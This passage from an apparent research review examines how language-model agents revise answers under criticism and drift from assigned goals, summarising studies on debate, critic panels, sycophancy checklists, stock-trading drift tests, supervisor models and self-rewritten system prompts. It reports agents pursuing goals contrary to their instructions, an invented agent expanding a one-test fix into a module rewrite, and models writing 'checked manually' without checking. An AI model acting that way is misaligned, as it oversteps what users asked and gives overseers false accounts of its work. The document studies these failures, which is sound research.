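The vote used three responses and the debates used six, so the mixed debate's lead over the vote, 18 problems for GPT-4o-mini, may come partly from the extra computation. Extra computation alone can't explain the larger gain from a debate in which all the copies wrote programs. GPT-4o-mini solved 67.1% of the problems after that debate, compared with 53.1% with a single program and 56.1% with a vote among three programs. Average accuracy can evidently rise in a debate. The gain may have come from running the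 code, since a program that crashes or gives an absurd result could give the second round something definite to fix.

Liu and colleagues did not mix different models, and Liang and colleagues mixed them only to study the judge. The argument here for mixing models relies on the earlier point that two different models are less likely to share a mistake than two copies of one model. If every copy has the same misconception, taking a vote among them doesn't correct it.

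### Critics for a failed attempt

*MAR* adds a panel of critics to Reflexion, in which a model reads notes on its failed attempts before trying again. The researchers first repeated the original experiments with a single model. On 100 hard questions from HotPotQA, which need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Reflexion raised GPT-3.5's score from 32% to 44%. The original study had reported a rise from 34% to 51%.

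The reflections in their logs often restated the faulty reasoning, justified it with more faulty logic, or suggested superficial edits, which they call confirmation bias. In programming tasks, the model repeated the same off-by-one errors from one attempt to the next. In the worst example, a function named "double_the_difference" was supposed to add up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the list's elements, and its next attempt did that. Nothing in the instructions called for this, and the idea apparently came from the function's name.

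In the new version, several GPT-3.5 critics with different roles each write a diagnosis of the failed attempt. For questions, the roles are a verifier, a sceptic, a logician and a creative thinker. For code, they are a senior engineer, a tester and a code reviewer. The critics discuss their diagnoses for up to two rounds, and a judge, also GPT-3.5, condenses the discussion into one note for the next attempt.

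| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 alone | Reflexion | Panel of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 32.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain over Reflexion on HotPotQA is three questions. The gain on programming is larger, but the panel had up to three attempts at each problem, while the researchers describe the Reflexion runs as having two. A third attempt alone could account for the difference. Reflexion's first attempt failed on 32.9% of the problems, and its second fixed 9.3 points of that, or 28% of the failures. If another ordinary retry fixed 28% of the remaining 23.6 points, the score would reach about 83%. The problems left after two attempts are harder, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the comparison still can't show how much the critics contributed.

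Both systems also had outside help, since they tried again only after a comparison with the known answer or a failed test had shown that the attempt was wrong. The same kind of one-bit signal let models in the previous section fix some of their answers. A system that has this signal runs little risk of spoiling right answers, because it normally leaves them alone. The panel made 300 to 400 calls to the model per task, about three times as many as Reflexion.

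### Checks recorded before the complaint

Pressure to reconsider can also come from a user who is wrong. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Nghi Bui of Google had agents write a private checklist before they read the user's next message. The checklist gives the main claims the work depends on, with the evidence for each (such as a passing test) and a confidence from 0 to 1. When the message arrives, the agent finds the claim that the message concerns and follows a fixed rule.

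| Recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if it is real |
| Below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing | Fix the part that the complaint concerns |

The method targets the overreaction to criticism that Kumaran and colleagues measured. Bui tested it on five Gemini models. In one experiment, agents judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements and then received a complaint that named no failing case. Without a checklist, their confidence fell about equally on requirements that the code met and on those that it did not, so the complaint did not help them tell the two apart. Without a checklist, they reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met (744 of 6,074). With one, they reversed 0.02% (1 of 6,130). An agent that ignored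 every complaint would have reversed none, so the result does not show whether the agents could still accept a good objection.

A smaller experiment also tested this. In 75 trials the user wrongly criticized a sound report or calculation, and in 25 the user pointed out a real flaw.

| Set-up | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Checklist written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
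| Checklist written before, without confidence numbers | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 |
| Checklist written before, with confidence numbers | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Bui attributes the gain to timing, because an agent that has already read the complaint writes a record that agrees with it. The comparison between the second and last rows supports this, but the third row shows that an early record is not enough. In that version, Bui replaced the rule about confidence below 0.5 with an instruction to change whatever the message contradicts, and a flat "that's wrong" contradicts everything. The early record seems to help only when a rule also lets the agent keep its work.

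Such a rule helps a lot even without a record. In a separate run on the same drafts, agents spoiled 35 of the 75 sound ones with no special instruction, 4 when told to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, and none with the full checklist. On exam questions where half the hints were valid and half mistaken, the checklist beat the plain instruction by 0.2 to 3.0 points on four models, counting both kinds of hint equally. These gains are modest, given that the checklist needs an extra call to the model on every turn.

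### Tests and tools

A test result differs from all of these because it contains information the model could not have produced by rereading its answer. In Bui's opening example, an agent's code passes all 153 tests, but the user objects without naming a failing case. The ordinary agent rewrites the code and breaks three tests. The agent with a checklist has the test results on record, so it keeps the code and asks which case failed.

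In 20 longer coding tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents without a checklist edited their code after 16 of 20 mistaken complaints, while agents with a checklist did so after 7 of 14. The agents with a checklist also completed 14 tasks, compared with 11 for those without, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.23).

A model's written claim to have checked something is no substitute for checking it. Bui had five models review exam answers without tools, and compared checklists that asked for evidence with checklists that asked only for claims and confidence. The models often filled in the evidence with phrases such as "checked manually". All five changed more right answers to wrong ones when they had to supply evidence, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 7.5% to 16.2%.

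Real tests help only as far as they cover the task. In another experiment, agents wrote and tested code, submitted it, and then received a complaint about one requirement. Hidden tests determined whether the complaint was justified. Before any complaint, between 1.9% and 9.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's submissions passed the hidden tests, depending on the set-up. A model that misreads a requirement will probably write a test with the same misreading, so tests written by someone else are more useful than its own.

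A faulty signal can be worse than none. HotPotQA's scoring compares answers letter by letter after minor clean-up. In one of the runs in *MAR*, the model answered "Stone Brewing Co." and the program marked it wrong because the answer key had "Stone Brewing". The model had already found the right brewery, but it kept searching in later attempts, and on the fifth it ran out of steps without an answer.

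### Loosening right answers along with wrong ones

As the first section showed, making a model less stubborn puts its right answers at risk. Protecting right answers may also protect wrong ones. Bui showed this most clearly by testing prompts that told models, with increasing force, to resist criticism. As the wording became stronger, the models rejected more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

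The checklist reduces this problem in some settings. When users reported real bugs in half-finished code, Gemini 3.5 Flash left 6 of 11 unaddressed if it was told only to stand firm. With a checklist that marked which parts were unfinished, it tried to fix all 11. But the experiment with hidden tests shows a drawback for every model.

| Model | Complaints without merit that led the agent to break working code | Valid reports that led to no edit | Tasks passed in the end |
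|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% → 9.1% | 55.3% → 71.1% | 3.6% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 9.4% | 0% → 11.8% | 28.2% → 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.1% → 4.3% | 0% → 21.4% | 40.7% → 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 0% | 16.7% → 38.5% | 13.5% → 26.4% |

(The first figure in each cell is without a checklist and the second is with one.)

All four models broke less working code but ignored more valid reports. Three of them still passed more tasks in the end. Part of the reason may be that an edit doesn't always fix the reported problem, so the ordinary agents probably failed to fix some of the problems they acted on.

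Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Bui proposes the formula

expected cost = [cost of breaking × share broken + cost of missing × share missed] / 2,

which assumes equal numbers of mistaken and valid complaints. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, if every ignored report counts as a miss and every edit as a repair, the checklist lowers the share broken by 16.7 points and raises the share missed by 21.8. It therefore pays only if breaking working code costs at least 21.8 / 16.7, or about 1.3, times as much as leaving a real bug in place. These rates come from a few dozen complaints in each set-up, so the ratio is rough, but for the other three models the same calculation also gives a ratio above 1.

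## How an agent's past actions hold it to a goal

An agent works in steps, and its context usually includes a record of its past actions. This record can influence the next step much as an earlier answer influences a revision. If an agent has bought oil shares for fifteen quarters, buying more is the natural continuation, even if its instructions now require something else.

An agent's goal, like the record of its past actions, is text in its context. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found, by altering a code model's activations, that the model often takes the goal from the task description again when it selects its next operation. The tasks were simple, and the model was not allowed to reason in writing. If larger agents work the same way, the instructions and the record both influence every step. The record helps keep the agent on its task while it agrees with the instructions, but it pulls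 the agent away from them if they change or if the record already departs from them. An agent's departure over time from the objective it was given is called goal drift.

### The stock-trading test

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in an agent that managed a simulated investment fund, with each step representing a quarter. The agent's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave it a system goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. The competing goal was profit. Each share served only one of these goals, so the researchers could tell from the agent's trades which goal it was pursuing.

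In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the competing goal but no order to change goals. In another, the system prompt gave it a temporary goal, such as making a profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice when the fund reached that size and return to its system goal.

All four models drifted in some settings. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, drift under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly, but this was not enough when the agent had to drop a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, kept almost perfectly to its system goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling old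 shares than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep pursuing its original goal by repeating its early actions. To return to that goal after pursuing a temporary one, it has to act unlike it did in most of its record.

### Copying from the record

A long temporary phase also puts more text between the system prompt and the current step, and this distance might itself cause drift. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure.

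They then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would write nonsense and never use its trading tools, which counts as maximum drift. The more nonsense the record contained, the more the agents drifted. Models that drifted more in the original test also tended to drift more here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The experiment also tests whether agents copy the form of earlier replies, which differs slightly from copying the goal behind them.

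Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found clearer evidence of copying in a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. They rewrote the record to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each addition against the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error could not make a correct addition count as wrong.

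Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the model's record of earlier answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models that did not reason before answering, including Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect with a correct record but got worse with a faulty one. Qwen3 models that did reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect over a single step. Agents built on small models became more likely to repeat a tool call that had just failed. In the test cases, that call was never the most likely next action before the failure, but afterwards it often was. The correct call, which usually differed from the failed one by only one name or value, also became more likely, but by less.

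### Drift inherited from a weaker model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test on newer models and changed the score. If A is the amount invested in shares that serve the system goal, M the amount in shares that work against it, and T the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T.

For a budget split 80/20 in favour of the system goal, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share of money that doesn't serve the system goal. Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole evaluation and compared them with a run without pressure. The new score describes the portfolio at a single step, so it can return to zero if the agent corrects its course.

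In the first experiment, the system goal was profit, and the agents were under pressure to lower emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, but all the newer models stayed at zero drift for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. This may be partly because, by the later steps, an agent that started well has many examples of its own good behaviour to follow.

The researchers then had the newer models continue from a 30-step record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Over the next ten steps, with the goal and the pressure unchanged, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In one run, Qwen3-235B described a renewable energy company as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability". That commitment came from GPT-4o-mini's record and contradicted the instructions, which gave profit as the only goal.

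Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the system goal. Results also varied between runs of the same model. All the runs started from a single record of drift, so we don't know whether another would have had the same effect.

GPT-5-mini was less reliable in a version with a temporary goal. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimizing emissions, then ten more in the phase when it should have been pursuing profit. The newer models took over for another ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift. When the temporary phase lasted 16 steps, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also consistently reached zero. Most models drifted more after the longer phase, as we would expect if they were copying from the record, but the longer phase also left them with more old shares to sell.

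### Naming the right goal without acting on it

Many of these agents correctly stated that their goal was now profit and spent each new budget on high-growth shares, but they kept the low-emission shares from the earlier phase. In a run where Qwen3-235B had completed the temporary phase itself, it wrote that profit was the sole objective and called two of its holdings prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system".

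Old holdings can keep an agent's drift score high even when every new purchase is right. Suppose an agent puts the same amount into low-emission shares in each of 32 quarters, then into high-growth shares in each of the next ten, without selling anything. If prices do not change, 32/42 of the portfolio is still in the wrong shares, so drift is 0.76.

Menon and colleagues still count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly told agents to include earlier investments when reallocating their budget. They also compared prompts with and without this instruction in the takeover experiment under pressure. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only with the instruction, which made little difference to most of the other models. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain some but not most of the failures.

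Models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where the system goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure was to put the most urgent cases first. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients there are four such pairs, so a queue that alternates between them, starting with an insured patient, has one pair in the wrong order and a drift of 0.25. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed noticeable drift. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. The two tasks also differ in length and in the values at stake, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

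### Changing the goal midway

In the goal-reversal test, the model had to act on a record it had produced itself. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal to minimizing emissions by editing the original system prompt, without sending a message to announce the change, and the agent continued for ten more steps. In both phases, the agent faced pressure to act against its current goal.

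The agent now had to move away from profit, so a high drift score relative to the old goal meant success. Menon and colleagues counted a run as a switch if this score averaged more than 0.8 over the last ten steps. This cutoff loses little information because agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched immediately. The table compares these results with the two takeover experiments.

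| Model | Consistently recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift under pressure | Consistently recovered after its 32-step temporary goal | Adopted the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No |
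| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

In one run, the standard Sonnet 4.5 ranked the available shares by growth, noted that it already owned the top three, and spent the whole quarterly budget on shares in two oil companies. In another, the reasoning version wrote that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and would sell its high-emission shares.

The reasoning version chose the right action but was wrong about its past. It had bought those shares while under instructions to maximize profit. The edit removed those instructions, so the context looked like a record of 15 quarters of disobedience, and the model had no other memory to check it against.

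This also suggests that reasoning can protect an agent in more than one way. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why old errors did not affect them. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, checked its holdings against its instructions.

A new system prompt was not enough to redirect standard Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B agents that had a record of pursuing another goal. The record may not have been the only cause, because the second phase also contained messages arguing for profit. The researchers tested the reversal in only one direction, and they do not report how these models handled the emissions goal under the same pressure with no earlier record.

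A separate experiment makes it less likely that Sonnet 4.5 simply wouldn't pursue low emissions. Models faced no pressure and had no long record. The system prompt told them to maximize profit, and a user message then told them to minimize emissions. The standard Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The two GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, and Qwen3-235B did so more often than the remaining models. Yet Qwen3-235B ignored its new system prompt in the reversal test, so a model that favors the system prompt over a user's message evidently won't always favor it over its own record.

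The reversal test has no separate critique step either. Every agent had a system prompt with an instruction to reason out loud before making a decision, so even the standard Sonnet 4.5 wrote an analysis, but it took the old goal for granted. Nobody asked it to check whether its past actions fitted its instructions. Comparing its two versions therefore measures the effect of reasoning before an action, and an explicit reflection step could have a different effect.

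### Whose record it is

Menon and colleagues ran the reversal test because earlier studies had found that models favour their own outputs. They suspected that an agent would be more likely to drift when its context contained its own messages. The results don't show whether they were right, because no agent received another agent's record of the same 15 steps. The takeover experiments did use another model's record, but the goals and lengths were different.

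The models may not have treated GPT-4o-mini's record as someone else's. The researchers prefilled it, which normally means placing the text in the model's own turns. If they did so here, the continuing model could have told only from the style that another model had written it. Kumaran and colleagues ran a control that attributed the model's answer to another model, but no one appears to have done the same with a record of actions.

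Arike and colleagues found some evidence that models have no special attachment to their own records. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's records of pursuing a temporary goal. Claude never bought the wrong shares when it continued its own record, but it sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less with Claude's record than with its own. The researchers made sure every record ended with over 95% of the portfolio in shares that served the temporary goal, so the difference may come from the reasoning that accompanied the trades. However, most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

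Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, compared how a model acts after its own decision with how it acts after a predecessor's, though with only one earlier decision in each case. In one condition, o4-mini gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, read how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the other condition, the prompt said that a predecessor had made the first choice.

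| First choice made by | Given to that division after poor results | Given to it after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After poor results, the model gave less to the division when it had made the first choice itself. After good results, the difference could be chance. People in the original experiment did the opposite and invested most in failing choices they were responsible for. However, when the model made the first choice, the prompt also warned that its job depended on sound judgment, which may explain its caution.

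o4-mini behaved very differently when the prompt described it as an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, although it had made no earlier decision in the conversation. The prompt also mentioned stock options tied to the division, a divorce and college fees, so the cause could be any of these. Still, the result shows that a story about past commitment can accompany heavy investment even without a record of the model's own actions.

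A direct test would show a model the same record of actions, labeled in one version as its own and in another as a predecessor's, and then change the goal. A third version would use a record written by another model but labeled as the tested model's own, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the model's familiarity with its own writing.

### Abandoning a plan and losing track of its object

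An agent can also fail without adopting a competing goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two such failures. In commitment drift, the agent's intention is missing from later contexts and it abandons its plan. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the agent loses the link between the goal and the object it concerns. If the plan is to open a door with a red key, an agent with commitment drift stops trying to open the door, while one with binding drift tries a blue key.

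Arjmandi built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Ordinary program code stored the plan outside the model, gave it to the model at each step, and tracked which object the plan referred to. He then removed parts of the system to see which failures appeared.

| What the agent kept | Abandonment | Binding error |
|---|---|---|
| Plan store and object links | 0.00 | 0.00 |
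| Plan store only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Object links only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neither | Undefined | Undefined |

Removing the plan store raised the abandonment score from 0 to 1.00, the maximum. To score an agent that had no stored plan, the program worked out what plan the full system would have made, without showing it to the agent. The score therefore means that the agent's actions did not match a plan it never saw. This result supports storing plans outside the model, but it doesn't show that the agent gave up a plan it had held.

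The experiment could not properly test binding drift. Other code still checked which object each action had hit and corrected the record, so removing the links had no measurable effect. Without both the store and the links, the agents never formed the kind of hypothesis needed for a plan, so neither score could be calculated.

The results in the table come from one game with three runs per condition, and the abandonment score was undefined in one of the three runs without a plan store. No agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. Keeping to a plan did not make these agents successful, and the study doesn't show whether it would help agents that can finish the task.

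### Other tasks and later models

Resistance to drift in the stock-trading test does not always carry over to other tasks. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini with a rule that favoured speed over security while comments in the code argued for security. The agent followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth of 12 steps. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it drifted little. The steady increase in violations looks like an effect of the agent's past actions, but the agent also read more arguments for security with each step, so the study can't separate the two effects.

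*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) agrees that recent models resist one-off pressure, but objects that the stock-trading and coding tests force a choice between two goals and measure no real consequences. Agents in ordinary use rarely face such a clear choice.

No one appears to have repeated the goal-reversal test on models released in 2026. In a related experiment, *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave later models 100 short scenarios. Each described three harmful actions already taken and offered two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral prompt and reasoning switched off where possible, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step.

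Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios, but in 47% when the researcher changed the order of the options. All the neutral-prompt scenarios described harmful past actions, so these figures alone can't show how much the record contributed. The record also appeared as a description in the user's message, which may affect a model less than a long series of actions in its own turns. The models that always chose a safe step may have been following their training to avoid harm, which would not necessarily help them drop a harmless but outdated goal.

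Newer agents can keep an unchanged goal through much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 build browser games from written specifications. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the longest took 14,407. In the development logs, agents rarely lost track of the goal, although even the best set-up scored only 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the specifications. These agents wrote a plan before they started building, and the task did not pressure them towards another goal. The results suggest that a long record need not make an agent lose its goal, but they don't show whether the agents would have adapted if someone had rewritten the specification halfway through.

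## Whether a reflection step steadies a goal or moves it

Having an agent stop and review its work can reduce or increase the agent's drift from its goal, depending on what it compares the work with.

A model becomes surer of an earlier answer when it sees that answer labelled as its own, whether or not the answer is right. If goals work the same way, an agent will be hard to move from whatever goal it has settled on, whether that is its assigned task or a departure from it.

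### Two standards for the same review

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix one failing test in an invoice program. The test fails because the program rounds the prices before adding them up. The agent moves the rounding to the end, and the test passes. The agent then finds that other functions round the same way and writes a new plan, "Rewrite the billing module so that all rounding happens in one place." Ten steps later, it has rewritten four of the module's six functions.

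The agent now reviews its work. If it compares the work with the user's request, it writes, "The test passed after the first edit. The user asked for nothing else, so I should undo the other changes." If it compares the work with its latest plan, it writes, "Four of six functions are done and all tests pass. Two remain."

Both reviews are accurate, and neither misses a fault in the code. But in the second, the model approves the departure, and that approval stays in the context as further support for the rewrite. A reviewer in a fresh session, given only the request and the changed files, could not make this mistake because it would not see the plan.

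Comparing the work with the request can also fail. The agent may reinterpret the request to fit what it has already done, for example by writing that a proper fix requires consistent rounding everywhere. If the system has replaced a long record with the agent's own summary, that summary may already describe the task as a rewrite. The first request is also the wrong standard if the user has since asked for the rewrite. The agent should compare its work with the user's current instruction, which may be neither the oldest nor the newest text in the context.

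### A two-state illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how entrenchment can look like stability. Suppose an agent is either on its goal or off it. At each step, it leaves the goal with probability d and returns with probability r. If p is the chance that it is off goal now, the chance at the next step is

p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × d.

In the long run this chance stops changing, which happens when p = d / (d + r). An agent that starts on its goal has the following chance of being off it after n steps:

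[d / (d + r)] × [1 − (1 − d − r)ⁿ].

With d = 0.02 and r = 0.08, the agent spends 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%, of its time off goal in the long run. One or both probabilities differ in the other rows of the table.

| Agent | d | r | Off goal after 10 steps | After 50 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.02 | 0.08 | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Both halved | 0.01 | 0.04 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
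| Returns cut to a quarter | 0.02 | 0.02 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| Departures halved, returns cut to a quarter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 9% | 26% | 33% |

Halving both probabilities makes the agent change state less often, as general entrenchment would. After ten steps it looks better than the starting case, with an 8% chance of being off its goal against 13%, but the long-run share of time it spends off the goal is the same. The average departure, which lasts 1/r steps, also lengthens from 12.5 steps to 25.

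The last row is the easiest to misread. After ten steps, this agent also looks steadier than the starting case, but in the long run it spends a third of its time off goal, compared with a fifth for the starting case.

A review against the current instruction should raise r. A review against the latest plan may lower d while the plan still matches the instruction, but it also lowers r once the plan no longer does. A short test that starts every agent on its goal mostly measures d, so it could make reviewing against the plan look helpful. To measure r, researchers have to start with agents that are already off their goal, as the inherited-drift experiments did.

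The calculation assumes that r stays constant. If an agent copies from its record, r probably falls the longer a departure lasts, which would make the long-run figures worse than those in the table.

### Reminders of the goal

A direct test would run the same agents with and without a reflection step, vary the standard they review against, and measure how often they leave their goal and how often they return to it. Such tests are hard to find. The closest is a study of reminders in which someone other than the model restates the goal.

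Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied drift in conversations. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, they played customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each customer had a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and some received a reminder of it at turns 4 and 7.

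The researchers measured drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)],

where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and a reference model give to each possible next token y. The reference was GPT-4.1, which saw the original goal and the whole conversation. D is 0 when the two models agree completely. A model that kept to its goal but expressed itself differently from GPT-4.1 would also score above 0, so the researchers had another model rate how well each reply fitted the goal, from 1 to 5.

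| Model playing the customer | Divergence, no reminders | With reminders | Rating, no reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders lowered divergence by 6% to 12% and raised ratings by about half a point or more. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives a second summary with very different values, in which the Llama 8B model has a divergence of 0.42 and a rating of 4.1 without reminders.

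Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at an equilibrium and does not grow without limit. They fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next with the line

change in D = a + b × D,

which gives an equilibrium of −a/b. The two-state calculation has the same form, since the change in p at each step is d − (d + r) × p. They read a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has drifted far.

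But b would also be negative without such a force. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Four of the six fitted values lie between −0.96 and −1.25. They suggest that divergence did not build up over these short conversations, but not that anything corrected it.

The fitted equilibria are also weak evidence for reminders. With reminders, the equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B. It fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B, but b in that fit was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a divergence 1 above the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 below it and then one about 2.1 above it, so the swings would keep growing.

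A reminder puts the instruction back into the recent context, so the model does not have to detect its own drift. The rewriting task came closer to testing reflection, because its system prompt instructed models to verify before each reply that they had met every constraint. In Dongre and colleagues' example, Llama 8B exceeded a 130-word limit twice, writing 170 and then 160 words, and returned to 125 after a reminder. This is only one example, and there was no condition without the instruction to verify for comparison, but it shows that such an instruction is not always enough.

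### A supervisor trained to intervene

A second model that watches the agent can also make the comparison with the goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a supervisor for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In one of their examples of goal drift, the agent's first search identified the actress it needed, but the agent then ran three more searches on the same film.

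After each step, the supervisor predicts a single word, yes or no, and the probability of "yes" determines how likely it is to intervene. If it intervenes, it reasons at length and writes an instruction for the agent. Supervision takes little compute because most steps need only the one-word prediction.

Shen and colleagues trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning. They returned to points in earlier searches, had the supervisor try several interventions at each, and let the agent finish after each one. They also let it finish without an intervention. For example, a search might score 0.3 without an intervention and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 with three different ones. The average of all four scores is 0.35, so training makes the first intervention more likely and the other two less likely.

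They compared this supervisor with two more familiar kinds of help from the same model: a plan written before the search and a check at the end. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, averaged over seven sets of questions. Some of these averages were calculated from the separate scores.

| Help for the search agent | Without training | With training |
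|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | – |
| Plan before the search | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Check at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Supervision during the search | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained supervisor raised the score by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per question. Without training, the supervisor raised it by only 1.84 points, and the check at the end, which most resembles ordinary self-critique, lowered it by about a point. The trained supervisor also raised the scores of three other agents not used in its training by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

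Supervision can itself cause drift, especially when several agents share a task. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, an agent assigned to verify answers put that role ahead of the task and kept rejecting answers that were already good enough. When an untrained supervisor intervened at every handover in a team of five agents, the score fell by 7.14 points and the average turn count rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points in the same position.

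These results measure answer quality, which depends on more than drift. The supervisor, Qwen3-8B, was a stronger model than the main search agent, Qwen2.5-7B, so it may also have contributed better ideas about what to search for. Its training on when to step in rewarded it for finding points where an intervention would change the result, for better or worse, whether or not the agent had drifted. The study also didn't include a search agent trained in the same way to review its own progress, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having a separate model do the review.

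### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In all these cases, the goal stays fixed outside the agent's control. The question is harder when a model may also rewrite the text it would be checked against. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov let six models rewrite their own system prompts.

Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it needed no further changes. A run normally ended after 20 versions if the model had not stopped by then. In "freedom" mode, the model had no assigned goal. In "happiness" mode, it had to make itself happier, and in "improvement" mode it had to make itself better, by whatever definition it chose. Each model did three runs in each mode, for a total of 54. The table shows how many runs ended because the model decided to stop.

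| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
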